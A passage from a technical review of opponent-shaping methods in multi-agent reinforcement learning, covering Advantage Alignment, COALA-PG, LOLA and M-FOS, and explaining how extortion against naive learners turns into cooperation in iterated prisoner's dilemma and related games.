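For the IPD, the researchers trained recurrent networks that took the whole history of a 16-round game as input, with $\gamma=0.9$. Averaged over ten random seeds, the probabilities of cooperating after each outcome were close to those of tit-for-tat. Training took 50 minutes on one A100 processor. As with LOQA, the paper reports the learned policy but no scores against other methods, and Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the policy by porting the released code, which was written for other games.

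Advantage Alignment agents, which took 30 minutes to train, performed about as well as LOQA agents in the Coin Game. Duque and colleagues matched ten trained agents of each kind against each other. Advantage Alignment agents earned 0.28 per step with one another and lost 0.08 against a player that always defects, both slightly worse than LOQA's results. The defector gained 0.15, less than it would have earned by cooperating. POLA earned more than Advantage Alignment when the two played each other, 0.24 to 0.18.

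The researchers also trained agents with one of the four sign cases switched off. The table shows each agent's reward per step.

| Case switched off | With a copy of itself | Against always cooperate | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.35 | −0.08 |
| Empathetic | 0.03 | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| Vengeful | 0.12 | 0.43 | −0.09 |
| Spiteful | 0.10 | 0.47 | −0.08 |

The empathetic case matters most. Without it, the agent takes nearly everything it can from a cooperator and earns almost nothing with a copy of itself. The two punishing cases are also necessary for cooperation between copies, but removing either one barely changes the result against an opponent that always defects. They seem to mainly affect what the agents learn during training, when both are still changing.

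### Negotiation with continuous offers

In the negotiation game, two agents divide several kinds of items. Each agent names a number between 0 and 5 for every item, and both do so at the same time. An agent that values an item at $v_a$ and bids $p_a$ against a bid of $p_o$ receives

$$r_a=\frac{p_a\,v_a}{\max(5,\;p_a+p_o)}$$

Every item is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. If both bid 5 for everything, each gets half of every item, and the average reward is 0.30 on the paper's scale. If each claims only the items it values at 5, both average 0.50. This is a dilemma because a high bid always gains the bidder something, even when the item is worth far more to the other agent.

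| Method | With a copy of itself | Against always defect | Defector's score in that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| PPO | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| PPO with summed rewards | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Always cooperate | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Ordinary PPO agents learned to bid high for everything. PPO agents that maximised the sum of both players' rewards did better together, but a defector could exploit them. Duque and colleagues conclude that Advantage Alignment solves the dilemma, since its agents cooperate with each other and resist exploitation. That conclusion is stronger than the scores justify. The agents achieved only a quarter of the possible gain over mutual defection, and a constant defector earned 0.34 against them, almost as much as the 0.35 they earned with each other, so a selfish co-player would have had little reason to start cooperating.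 Training was also unstable, so the researchers used the networks from the point in training with the best return instead of the final ones.

### A shared resource with seven players

Commons Harvest Open is one of the games in Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments. Seven agents pick apples from six bushes and get 1 point for each apple. A picked apple is more likely to grow back if there are other apples nearby, and it never grows back if there are none. If everyone picks quickly, the bushes die out. Each agent sees only its surroundings, as raw pixels, and can "zap" other agents.

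With more than two players, the method adds up the advantages of all the co-players:

$$A^{i*}_t=A^i_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^i_k\Big)\sum_{j\ne i}A^j_t$$

The sum over past rounds contains only the agent's own advantages and does not distinguish between the players who caused them. If one neighbour strips a bush, the term discourages actions that would help any other player, including those who held back.

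Duque and colleagues used the PPO version with a transformer. In each training game, five current copies of the agent played with two earlier versions of it. The experiment took 24 hours on one Nvidia L40S GPU. In the tests, five copies played with two agents trained to exploit the others. The score is the average reward of the five copies, on a scale where a random agent gets 0 and a strong selfish baseline gets 1. Advantage Alignment scored 1.78 and 1.48 in the two test scenarios, an average of 1.63. The other methods, including versions of PPO and of two Melting Pot baselines that rewarded agents for the group's success, averaged no more than 0.94.

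The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, as the Melting Pot contest's rules specify, so it does not show the result of a typical run. The agents' behaviour also varied with $\beta$. At $\beta=0.5$, most runs produced agents that ate apples as fast as they could. At $\beta=2$, the agents took turns around the bushes and left some apples on each. This policy had the highest collective return, but greedy players could exploit it, and it did poorly in the tests. The winning agents, with $\beta=1$, picked apples with moderate restraint. They preserved the resource by defending territory as well as by sharing it, with each agent guarding a bush and zapping anyone who came near.

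### A climate-investment simulation

Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied the method to InvestESG, an existing simulation of companies and investors under climate risk. By default it has five companies and three investors and runs for 100 simulated years. Each year, investors decide which companies to hold, and each company decides what share of its capital to spend on mitigating climate change. Extreme heat, heavy rain and drought strike at random and reduce the companies' capital. The yearly probability of each is

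$$P_t=P_0+\frac{\mu\,t}{1+\alpha\tilde\lambda\,U_t}$$

where $U_t$ is all the mitigation spending so far, $\mu$ and $\tilde\lambda$ are constants from the original calibration, and $\alpha$ is a multiplier that the researchers added. Mitigation lowers the risk for everyone, but only the company that pays for it bears the cost.

With the original calibration ($\alpha=1$), the simulation was not much of a dilemma. Even investors who cared almost exclusively about companies' environmental scores ended up with about the same total wealth and mitigation as purely selfish ones. The researchers proved, for a simplified version, that a dilemma exists only when mitigation is moderately effective. If it is too weak, it is not worth the cost even for the group, and if it is strong enough, each company will pay for it out of self-interest. They chose $\alpha=70$, where different incentives began to produce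 clearly different behaviour. The results therefore describe a world in which mitigation reduces climate risk far more readily than in the version calibrated to climate estimates, which limits how far they apply to actual policy.

The baselines were PPO agents that learned independently, PPO agents whose investors received bonuses for favouring greener companies, and agents that maximised the sum of everyone's rewards. The last group included MAPPO, in which a shared network with access to the whole simulation estimates values during training. The Advantage Alignment agents received no green bonus. They ended with the highest total wealth and spent the least on mitigation, while the final climate risk was the same as in the PPO runs. The Advantage Alignment agents spent on mitigation only when the risk was rising and divided the cost, while the PPO companies spent erratically throughout.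 Capital was also more evenly distributed among the companies with Advantage Alignment.

In a further test with up to ten agents, Advantage Alignment kept finding the best collective outcome, while the summed-reward methods stopped finding it once there were more than two companies and two investors. Duque and colleagues suggest that with many agents, a summed reward makes it hard to tell whose action caused which gain.

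Two details of the set-up favour a good collective result. All the companies in an Advantage Alignment run shared one network, as did all the investors, whereas each PPO agent had its own. The researchers say that sharing made Advantage Alignment more stable and PPO worse, so they compared each method in its better form. They also tuned both methods to maximise total wealth, then compared them on that same measure. Since every agent in a run used the same method, the experiment does not show whether a single company could have profited by switching to ordinary PPO and leaving mitigation to the others.

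The study also offers an explanation for the cooperation. The network that estimates values, called the critic, lags behind a policy that is improving, so rewards keep turning out higher than it predicted. The estimated advantages are then positive on average, and so is the sum of past advantages. If $b$ is the average of that sum, the modified advantage contains the term

$$\beta\gamma\,b\sum_{j\ne i}A^j_t$$

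which rewards the agent for helping the others regardless of how they have behaved. If $\beta\gamma b$ were 1, the agent would value everyone's reward equally. With a perfect critic, $b$ is zero and the effect disappears. Duque and colleagues argue that this early bias keeps agents from falling into mutual defection before reciprocity develops. They support this with a mathematical argument, without an experiment that separates the bias from the intended effect. The argument also works in reverse. When returns are falling, as they do when naive learners drift towards defection, the critic predicts too much and the bias favours harming the others.

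### Is the term designed by hand?

A critic can object that the researchers built in the cooperation themselves, because the added term multiplies the agent's past advantages by the co-player's advantage, which is close to an explicit instruction to reciprocate. Duque and colleagues answer that they derived the term from two assumptions, that every agent maximises its own return and that co-players follow a softmax policy. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), which applies the method to language models, likewise stresses that the rule is "derived mathematically".

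This answers part of the objection. The derivation never rewards the agent for the co-player's welfare, and the negotiation game shows that this makes a difference, because a defector gained less from Advantage Alignment agents than from agents trained on summed rewards. But the researchers did build in a theory of how co-players respond, and as with LOQA, the term is not justified when a co-player does not fit that theory.

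Several parts of the working method also came from experiment, including the weighting of past rounds and the value of $\beta$. In the derivation, $\beta$ describes how sharply the co-player responds to its Q-values, but the researchers set it separately for each game, at 0.3 for the IPD, 0.25 for the Coin Game, 3 for negotiation, 1 for the commons and 0.2 for the investment simulation. Behaviour in the commons changed from greed to restraint over a fourfold range of $\beta$. The early bias in the investment study was another source of cooperation, one not intended in the original derivation.

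The other objection is that, like LOQA, the method needs the co-player's rewards during training, when it fits a second critic to them to calculate $A^2_t$. In the negotiation game, Duque and colleagues made both players' valuations public because this access would otherwise have given their agent an unfair edge over PPO. Once trained, the agent no longer needs the second critic, since its policy uses only its own observations. None of these experiments tested training without access to the co-player's rewards.

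## COALA-PG: a policy gradient for agents whose co-players are learning

LOQA and Advantage Alignment predict a co-player's reaction by assuming it has a softmax policy, and they need access to its rewards. COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients) needs neither the assumption nor the rewards. The agent plays a long series of games against a co-player that learns between them, so the agent's later rewards reflect how its behaviour affected that learning. M-FOS and Shaper work in the same way. Meulemans and colleagues (ICLR 2025) added a policy gradient that is correct on average even when the co-player learns from many games at once.

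### Parallel games and a single long memory

Meulemans and colleagues start from the fact that a co-player normally bases each update on a batch of games, because a single game's result is too noisy. One game of $T$ steps is an inner episode. The two players play a minibatch of $B$ inner episodes in parallel, and then the co-player takes one learning step. They repeat this $M$ times. Each of the $B$ parallel sequences of $M$ inner episodes is a meta-trajectory of $MT$ steps, and together they make up a meta-episode. In the IPD experiments, $T$ was 10, $B$ was 16 and $M$ was 20, so in each meta-episode an agent played 3,200 rounds against a naive learner that updated after every 160.

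The agent's own weights change only at the end of a meta-episode, and until then it adapts in context. Its policy $\pi_\theta(a_l\mid h_l)$ is a sequence model that takes the long history $h_l$ as input, which is everything the agent has observed since the start of the meta-trajectory. As in Shaper, this single policy replaces the two separate policies used in M-FOS.

The $B$ copies of the agent share their weights but not their memories, so each copy sees only its own meta-trajectory. Shaper blends the memories of its parallel copies at every step, so each has some information about all the games the co-player is learning from. Meulemans and colleagues kept the copies separate so that the same network could also play a single game against another learning-aware agent. Keeping them separate may do little harm, since Khan and colleagues found that blending made M-FOS learn faster in the IPD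 but did not significantly help Shaper.

With these definitions, shaping becomes an ordinary single-agent problem with hidden information. The hidden part consists of the state of the $B$ games and the co-player's current parameters, and the co-player's learning rule is one of the rules by which the environment changes. The agent maximises its total reward per meta-trajectory, averaged over the batch:

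$$\bar J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{l=1}^{MT} r^b_l\Big]$$

Here $r^b_l$ is the agent's reward in game $b$ at step $l$, where $l$ does not reset between episodes.

### The gradient

The paper's central theorem gives the policy gradient of this objective. If step $l$ falls in episode number $m_l$, that episode ends at step $m_lT$, and

$$\nabla_\theta\bar J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{l=1}^{MT}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^b_l\mid h^b_l)\Big(\frac1B\sum_{k=l}^{m_lT}r^b_k+\frac1B\sum_{b'=1}^{B}\ \sum_{k=m_lT+1}^{MT}r^{b'}_k\Big)\Big]$$

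The first term in the large brackets is the reward from the rest of the current episode, in the same game as the action. The second is the reward from all later episodes in all $B$ games. The proof starts from the standard policy gradient, which credits each action with every reward that comes after it in any game. An action can affect the other games only through the co-player's update, which happens at the end of the episode. Rewards in the other games before that update do not depend on the action, so their terms average to zero and drop out of the formula.

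A more obvious approach would treat every meta-trajectory as a separate run and average over them:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{l=1}^{MT}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^b_l\mid h^b_l)\sum_{k=l}^{MT}r^b_k\Big]$$

COALA-PG differs from this per-trajectory estimator in three ways. First, it uses later rewards from the whole batch, because the co-player's update changes its play in every game. Second, it sums the gradient terms of the $B$ games instead of averaging them. Each game supplies only $1/B$ of the data for the co-player's update, so each action has less influence as the batch grows, and averaging would make the learning signal disappear. Third, it multiplies the current episode's reward by $1/B$ to keep it in proportion to the later rewards.

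With $1/B$ at the front of both formulas, the only difference is that COALA-PG sums the later rewards of all $B$ games, while the per-trajectory estimator sums those of only one.

### An example with two parallel games

Suppose there are two parallel games ($B=2$) with two episodes each, and look at one action in the first episode of the first game. If the agent defects, it earns 2 now and 0 in the second episode of both games, because the co-player has learned to defect. If the agent cooperates, it earns −1 now and 2 in the second episode of each game. Cooperating is better, with a total of 3 compared with 2. The table shows the weight each estimator puts on making the action more likely.

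| Estimator | Defecting | Cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | ½·2 + ½·(0 + 0) = 1 | ½·(−1) + ½·(2 + 2) = 1.5 |
| Per-trajectory | ½·(2 + 0) = 1 | ½·(−1 + 2) = 0.5 |
| M-FOS | 2 + ½·(0 + 0) = 2 | −1 + ½·(2 + 2) = 1 |

COALA-PG's weights are the true totals divided by the number of games, and they favour cooperating. The per-trajectory estimator favours defecting because it leaves out the reward of 2 in the second game.

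The error grows with the size of the batch. Suppose an action reduces the agent's reward by $c$ now and later adds $g$, spread evenly over the $B$ games. The action is worth taking whenever $g>c$. The per-trajectory estimator counts only $g/B$ of the gain, so it reinforces the action only if $g>Bc$. With 16 parallel games, it would reinforce teaching the co-player to cooperate only if the later gain were more than 16 times the immediate loss.

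### M-FOS, Shaper and LOLA-DICE

M-FOS is biased in the same direction. Lu and colleagues did not explain in their paper how the method handles a batch, so Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed its policy gradient from the released code. This gradient averages later rewards over the whole batch but counts the current episode in full, without the factor $1/B$, so the current episode gets $B$ times too much weight relative to the future. One sentence in the results section of the COALA-PG paper can be read as stating the opposite, but the formulas in its appendix confirm that the current episode is overweighted. Meulemans and colleagues also measured the two parts of the gradient during IPD training and found that the part from future episodes was far too small in both M-FOS and the per-trajectory estimator.

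The bias affects only the version of M-FOS that uses sampled games and a policy gradient. Lu and colleagues calculated the return of each episode exactly in their matrix games, including the IPD, and M-FOS agents learned to cooperate there.

Shaper avoids the weighting problem because it is trained with evolution strategies, which use only the total reward of a whole series of episodes. But they ignore which actions led to the reward, and policy gradients are efficient because they use this information. Khan and colleagues nevertheless found that evolution worked much better in long games. In their grid-world prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS scored 15.5 points an episode when trained with evolution strategies and 7.4 when trained with reinforcement learning. The missing factor of $1/B$ may be part of the reason, though nobody has tested this. Meulemans and colleagues did not run Shaper in their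 experiments, so it is unclear how much better a correct policy gradient is than evolution.

LOLA-DICE, an improved version of LOLA, can look several learning steps ahead but still needs higher-order derivatives and a model of the co-player's learning. COALA-PG gets comparable information by trial and error. Random variation in the batch of games changes the co-player's update, and the gradient reinforces actions that came before favourable updates. Meulemans and colleagues proved that the two methods pursue similar objectives if the COALA-PG agent's memory is limited to the current episode and its naive co-players start from the other agents' current parameters. Even then, LOLA-DICE counts only the reward after the last anticipated step, while COALA-PG counts the reward over the whole course of learning. The researchers acknowledge that differentiating gives more detailed information when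 the model of the co-player is accurate, but that detail can do harm when the model is wrong.

### Neural networks in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Meulemans and colleagues ran their experiments with Hawk, a recurrent network whose computation grows linearly with the length of the history. Large Hawk models perform about as well as transformers, but these were small, with a single recurrent layer of width 32. The naive learners used the same kind of network and learned by a standard policy-gradient method. The baselines were the per-trajectory estimator, M-FOS and LOLA-DICE. M-FOS used the same single network as COALA-PG instead of its original pair of networks, so the comparison tests the update rule rather than the network design. The researchers tuned each method separately, then ran it with five new random seeds. In the IPD, tuning led to the same settings for every method, which makes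 it more likely that the differences in results come from the update rules.

The first experiment trained agents against naive learners only. COALA-PG agents learned to extort them and earned considerably more than the baselines. They seldom defected early in a meta-episode, while the naive learner was learning to cooperate, and exploited it towards the end, when they had little to lose because each meta-episode ended after 20 episodes. M-FOS agents defected from the beginning and earned less. The per-trajectory estimator produced identical results, as the formulas predict, because both estimators undervalue the future by the same factor.

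In the second experiment, four learning-aware agents trained in a mixed pool, where each met a naive learner 75% of the time and another learning-aware agent otherwise. COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with each other while extorting the naive learners. LOLA-DICE agents also learned to cooperate, but they had access to their co-players' parameters. Pools of M-FOS agents and pools of agents trained with the per-trajectory estimator ended in mutual defection. COALA-PG agents also failed to cooperate when the researchers removed the naive learners, as the researchers had predicted from their exact-gradient analysis of the game. Lee and colleagues had to rebuild the method because there is no released code. They reproduced the extortion of naive learners but not the cooperation in the mixed pool.

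COALA-PG can also change the outcome for a different kind of learning-aware agent. M-FOS agents trained among themselves had ended in defection. When Meulemans and colleagues trained a COALA-PG agent and an M-FOS agent together, alongside naive learners, the two averaged rewards of 0.850 and 0.853 a round, where full cooperation would give 1. They did not train COALA-PG with LOLA because they considered the match unfair. Each LOLA agent's entire training would be one meta-trajectory for the COALA-PG agent. It would learn how LOLA agents develop by meeting many fresh ones, while no LOLA agent would ever see COALA-PG learn. The researchers expected COALA-PG to extort LOLA as it does a naive learner.

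The policy receives no privileged information about co-players and has to infer from a co-player's behaviour what kind of agent it is facing. The training procedure does use such information, although Meulemans and colleagues state that the method needs none. It applies the COALA-PG formula to games against naive learners and the ordinary policy gradient to games against learning-aware agents, whose weights stay fixed during a meta-episode, so their parallel games are independent. It also requires knowing which games belong to the same batch and when the co-player updates.

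The method also needs many co-players that start learning from scratch. Each of the 3,000 training updates in the first experiment used 128 of them, for a total of more than a billion rounds. A simulation can supply them, but an agent that deals with independent parties cannot restart those parties. The guarantee that the gradient is correct on average also assumes that the co-players' learning rules stay the same. In a mixed pool, the other learning-aware agents change after every meta-episode, and the gradient does not account for these changes, just as a naive learner does not account for changes in its co-players. Weis and colleagues, three of whom also worked on COALA-PG, later argued that dividing agents into naive and learning-aware ones is unnecessary.

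### CleanUp-lite

To test the method in a game where cooperating takes many steps, Meulemans and colleagues simplified CleanUp, one of the Melting Pot games, to two players on a grid of 5 by 4 squares. One edge column is a river and the opposite one is an orchard. A player gets 1 point for each apple it picks in the orchard, but apples stop growing when the river is dirty. If there are $P$ patches of dirt in the river, a new apple appears at each step with probability

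$$1-\min\big(1,\;P/3\big)$$

When the river is clean, an apple therefore grows at every step as long as there is room. One patch of dirt lowers the chance to two in three, and three patches stop growth. A new patch appears with probability 0.35 at each step. Players remove dirt by moving onto it, but get no reward for doing so. The game begins with three patches and no apples, so no one can score until a player removes some dirt.

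A player on its own would divide its time between the river and the orchard. With two players, each does best if the other does the cleaning. A player can "zap" the other from up to two squares away. A zap succeeds 90% of the time and freezes the target for five steps, which lets a player punish a free-rider or keep a rival away from the apples. Both players see the whole grid.

When Meulemans and colleagues trained agents against naive learners only, with 100 episodes of 64 steps in each meta-trajectory, COALA-PG agents earned more than M-FOS agents and agents trained with the per-trajectory estimator. They did so by getting the naive learners to zap less often, which left both players more time to work, and to do more of the cleaning than the COALA-PG agent, which kept the river cleaner and produced more apples. Although the COALA-PG agent took advantage of the naive learners, the gap between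 the two players' cleaning times was smaller than with the baselines, and the naive learners earned more than they did against the other methods' agents.

In the mixed pool, three learning-aware agents trained with one another and with naive learners. COALA-PG agents again earned more among themselves than the baseline agents did. They shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped less as training went on, eventually less than in the experiment with only naive learners. This behavior is better evidence of cooperation than the rewards alone, because a pair could also earn a high total if one player did all the cleaning.

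The naive agents in this pool, however, already knew how to play. A new agent takes too long to learn CleanUp-lite for the experiment to be practical, so at every training iteration the researchers made each naive agent a copy of one of the current learning-aware agents. The copy could remember only the current episode, and they discarded it after five episodes of learning. The naive agents therefore began with the habits of the agents that were trying to shape them. LOLA similarly imagines a naive learner that starts from the co-player's current policy. The experiment shows that learning-aware agents can learn to cooperate when their naive co-players start as copies of learning-aware agents, but it did not test whether they would do so in a pool of naive learners that had developed separately.

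## Why extortion turns into cooperation in a mixed group

COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with each other only when their training pool included naive learners. Meulemans and colleagues explain why with a smaller study in the same paper, which uses a version of the IPD simple enough to calculate every return and gradient exactly. Their explanation is that playing against naive learners teaches an agent to extort, playing against another extortioner then teaches it to cooperate, and a mixed group applies both pressures at once.

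### An exact model of the game

Every agent in the study has a memory-one policy. Two such policies determine a matrix $W$, which holds the probabilities of moving from each outcome of one round (CC, CD, DC or DD) to each outcome of the next. If $s_0$ lists the probabilities of the four outcomes in the opening round and $r^1=(1,-1,2,0)$ lists agent 1's payoffs, its discounted return is

$$V^1=r^{1\top}(I-\gamma W)^{-1}s_0$$

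where $I$ is the identity matrix. There is no sampling noise, so any failure to cooperate comes from the incentives and the learning rule.

A naive learner starts with a random policy $\nu_0$ and repeatedly takes a step up the gradient of its own return. The learning-aware agent keeps the same policy $\theta^1$ during this time and maximises the sum of its returns over the whole course of the learner's $M$ updates:

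$$\sum_{m=0}^{M}V^1(\theta^1,\nu_m),\qquad \nu_{m+1}=\nu_m+\eta\,\nabla_{\nu}V^2(\theta^1,\nu_m)$$

The researchers differentiated through all of the learner's steps, which requires full knowledge of the learner. The study therefore examines the incentives a learning-aware agent faces, while COALA-PG is the practical method for acting on them.

When two learning-aware agents meet, each follows the ordinary gradient of its own return, as in COALA-PG training. In a mixed group, an agent combines the two gradients, with a weight $w$ on games against naive learners:

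$$w\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\sum_{m=0}^{M}V^1(\theta^1,\nu_m)+(1-w)\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

The second term is the rule that a naive learner uses.

### Extorting a naive learner

Across 32 random seeds, learning-aware agents that played only naive learners learned to force them into unfair cooperation. The learning-aware agents did so even when they started out always defecting.

Meulemans and colleagues tested whether this was extortion in Press and Dyson's sense by fitting the formula for extortionate zero-determinant strategies to the policies from 64 runs. The formula matched these policies well but could not match 64 random ones. An exact match was unlikely for two reasons. Press and Dyson's theory has no discounting, whereas these agents used $\gamma=0.999$. The agents also maximised their reward over the whole of the learner's learning, so an agent could gain by giving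 up some of its final share to make the learner cooperate sooner. The paper reports how well the formula fits but not the extortion factors.

### Why two extortioners yield to each other

In the next experiment, the researchers took agents that had learned to extort naive learners and trained them against each other. Both became cooperative. The same happened when an agent trained against itself.

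A second extortioner that follows the ordinary gradient is pushed towards cooperation, just as a naive learner is. Let $p$ and $q$ again be the co-player's chances of cooperating after the agent has cooperated and after it has defected. Without discounting, each extra round of cooperation gains the agent $2(p-q)-1$, so it does better by yielding if $p-q$ is above 1/2. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) shows that for other payoffs the threshold is the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit.

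The extortioner with a factor of 2 has $p=0.8$ and $q=0$. For each extra round in which its co-player cooperates, the co-player gives up 1 and gets back 1.6 on average, a net gain of 0.6. The extortioner gains 1.2 from the same round, but this unfairness doesn't affect the co-player's gradient, which depends only on the co-player's own reward.

When two of these extortioners play each other, cooperation dies out because neither ever cooperates after a defection, and both average 0. Either could do better by occasionally cooperating after a defection, because the other responds with cooperation four times out of five. The gradient therefore raises $q$ first. Once there is some cooperation to respond to, reciprocating more reliably also raises an extortioner's payoff, so $p$ rises too.

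If the two players are identical and learn at the same pace, Wolfe and Plotkin's formulas imply that $(1-p)^2+q^2$ stays constant as they learn. The pair then passes through these stages:

| Cooperates after cooperation ($p$) | Cooperates after defection ($q$) | Rounds in which each cooperates | Average payoff of each | Gain from one more cooperative round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.60 |
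| 0.83 | 0.10 | 37% | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 0.87 | 0.15 | 53% | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The last column stays positive, so neither player has a reason to stop yielding before both always cooperate. If players sometimes make mistakes, $q$ continues to rise until $p-q$ reaches 1/2. With $p$ close to 1, this means forgiving about half of all defections, a policy known as generous tit-for-tat. At that point a player can no longer gain by cooperating more or less, but if its co-player became any more forgiving, it would gain by defecting. The players still cooperate in nearly every round, because they almost always answer cooperation with cooperation.

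Yielding doesn't lead to full cooperation from every starting point. Two identical extortioners with $p=0.6$ and $q=0$, which gives an extortion factor of 7, get stuck when $p-q$ falls to 1/2. At that point each cooperates in only about 24% of rounds. Meulemans and colleagues' agents had more complex policies and discounted future rewards, so they would have followed a different path from the one in the table.

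Extortion turns into cooperation only if the extortioners keep learning. In a tournament with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Lee and colleagues froze the weights of M-FOS and Shaper agents that had trained only against naive learners, then matched them against each other. The agents earned 1.42 and 1.35 a round, while mutual cooperation would have earned each of them 3. This also helps explain why Lu and colleagues could train M-FOS agents to cooperate by pairing them mostly with naive learners at first and with each other later.

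Biologists had found a similar pattern in evolving populations, where successful strategies spread by reproduction or imitation. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that zero-determinant strategies are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive ones. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) concluded that extortion cannot be the outcome of evolution but can help cooperation emerge. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart (2013) found that generous zero-determinant strategies, which forgive defecting opponents, dominate in evolving populations. The learning agents reach similar behaviour by a different process, in which each extortioner changes its own policy instead of being replaced by a competitor.

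### What naive learners do for the group

Meulemans and colleagues then trained a group that contained both naive and learning-aware agents from the start. The learning-aware agents reached robust cooperation with each other, but in a group without naive learners they remained in mutual defection. With $w=0$, only the ordinary gradient is left, so the learning-aware agents are effectively naive learners and fail for the same reasons.

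Naive learners help because they make constant defection unprofitable. Suppose a learning-aware agent always defects. Its naive co-player starts with a random policy, so it sometimes cooperates, which produces the outcome DC. If the agent becomes slightly more likely to cooperate after DC, it loses a little immediate reward but rewards the co-player for cooperating. The co-player then learns to cooperate more, or at least drifts towards defection more slowly, and each extra cooperative move is worth 2 to the agent.

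The researchers confirmed numerically that, at constant defection, the gradient changes only the agent's response to DC. Cooperating in the opening round or after DD would lower the agent's reward without rewarding cooperation, and CC and CD never occur because the agent never cooperates. Games against other constant defectors never produce DC, so changing the agent's response to it doesn't affect its reward in those games. Mutual defection therefore stops being a Nash equilibrium for any $w$ above zero.

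In a further experiment with eight seeds, the agents started with about a 1% chance of cooperating in every situation. They quickly learned to shape naive learners, but took longer to cooperate with each other, because shaping naive learners gave them no reason to cooperate in the opening round. Once they responded to each other's cooperation, cooperating in the opening round increased their reward, and they switched to cooperation fairly abruptly.

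Mutual tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium in the mixed group either. Agents that started with tit-for-tat moved to a somewhat different policy that made naive learners cooperate sooner. These agents still cooperated fully with each other.

### LOLA and the number of look-ahead steps

LOLA agents cooperate without any naive learners in the group. Meulemans and colleagues attribute this to how a LOLA agent models its co-player. It simulates a naive learner that starts from the other LOLA agent's current parameters and takes one or more learning steps. Part of the agent's gradient comes from its influence on these steps and pushes it toward extortion. The rest comes from its reward against the simulated co-player after those steps. With only a few steps, the simulated co-player is still much like the real one, an extortioner, and the agent does better by yielding to it. After many steps, the simulated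 co-player has already yielded, so the agent has no incentive to yield itself. The same is true of the real co-player, so neither yields.

To test this, the researchers trained pairs of LOLA-DICE agents with exact gradients over 64 seeds, using 1, 2, 3, 10 or 20 look-ahead steps. Agents with few steps learned to cooperate, while those with many earned little. The researchers then froze a policy learned with 20 steps and trained a new naive learner against it. The policy extorted the learner into unfair cooperation. A constant defector would not have produced any cooperation in the learner, so the low rewards between LOLA agents came from two extortioners facing each other.

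The explanation also suggests adding back the ordinary gradient against the real co-player, which improved the results for agents with many look-ahead steps. The ordinary gradient made up 25% of the mixture for 3 steps, 40% for 10 and 60% for 20, with none added for 1 or 2. The researchers set these weights separately for each case, so an agent would still need some way to find the right balance. Step size should matter as well as the number of steps, because both determine how far the imagined co-player moves. In this experiment, the imagined co-player's step size was 10 for a single look-ahead step and 5 in all other cases.

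### How general is the mechanism?

Meulemans and colleagues describe short-sighted agents as essential for full cooperation among far-sighted ones, but LOLA shows that imagined naive learners can be enough. Wolfe and Plotkin show that even a population of only naive learners can cooperate if some learn faster than others. They simulated 2,500 agents that responded only to the co-player's last move and followed the gradient of their average payoff against the whole population. The agents ended in constant defection when they all learned at the same rate, but approached generous tit-for-tat when their rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39.

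In both cases, the agents soon stopped forgiving defections. With varied rates, however, some slow learners were still likely to reciprocate cooperation by then. Agents that never forgive but reciprocate more than half the time are extortioners by Press and Dyson's definition. These agents made cooperation profitable for others, much as the extortioners did in the two-player example. A slow learner also resembles a learning-aware agent in that its policy barely changes while faster agents adapt to it. Wolfe and Plotkin's model leaves out most other extortionate strategies, and they say including them might change the result.

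Lee and colleagues report cooperation in the IPD after training only in self-play with a variant of DUOS, their method for learning an update rule. This is weaker evidence that naive learners are unnecessary, because training credited each copy with the average of their two rewards. The agents therefore had a direct incentive to help each other.

The share of naive learners a group needs is unclear. The equilibrium argument only requires a share above zero, but if the share is too small, the push away from defection may be too weak, and too large a share favours extortion. Meulemans and colleagues tested only one mixture in their COALA-PG experiments, with 75% naive learners.

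A rough calculation shows how common naive learners must be for extortion to beat tit-for-tat among memory-one agents, which cannot recognise whom they are playing. An extortioner with a factor of 2 earns 1.2 a round against a naive learner that now always cooperates, while a tit-for-tat player earns 1. Against a tit-for-tat player, the extortioner averages 0 in the long run, while another tit-for-tat player earns 1. Extortion therefore earns more than tit-for-tat only if more than five-sixths of the games are against naive learners. If the other learning-aware agents forgive one defection in five, the threshold falls to about 63%. COALA-PG agents can avoid this trade-off because their long memory lets them extort naive learners and cooperate with each other.

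The result also depends on how the agents learn. When Weis and colleagues repeated the steps with agents that adapt within an episode, some pairs of extortioners trained with a standard policy-gradient method moved towards cooperation and then fell back into defection. Lee and colleagues also failed to reproduce cooperation in the mixed pool, which is another reason to treat the last step as less well established than the first.

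Meulemans and colleagues experimented only with symmetric games, but Wolfe and Plotkin's threshold extends easily to unequal payoffs. If player 1 loses $c_1$ by cooperating and gains $b_2$ when player 2 cooperates, player 1 benefits from yielding when player 2's $p-q$ exceeds $c_1/b_2$. Player 2 has a separate threshold, and both must be met for the players to yield to each other. A policy that makes cooperation worthwhile for one player might be too harsh for the other, but none of these studies tested this. Wolfe and Plotkin varied the ratio of benefit to cost for all players together. Cooperation became more common as the ratio rose, and at some low ratios no amount of variation in learning rates could sustain it.

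Other games may give extortioners different incentives. In Lee and colleagues' version of Chicken, both players get 3 if they swerve and 0 if they crash. M-FOS and Shaper agents trained only against naive learners earned 0.06 and 0.26 a round against each other. The researchers did not go on to train these agents together, so it is unknown whether they would have learned to yield.

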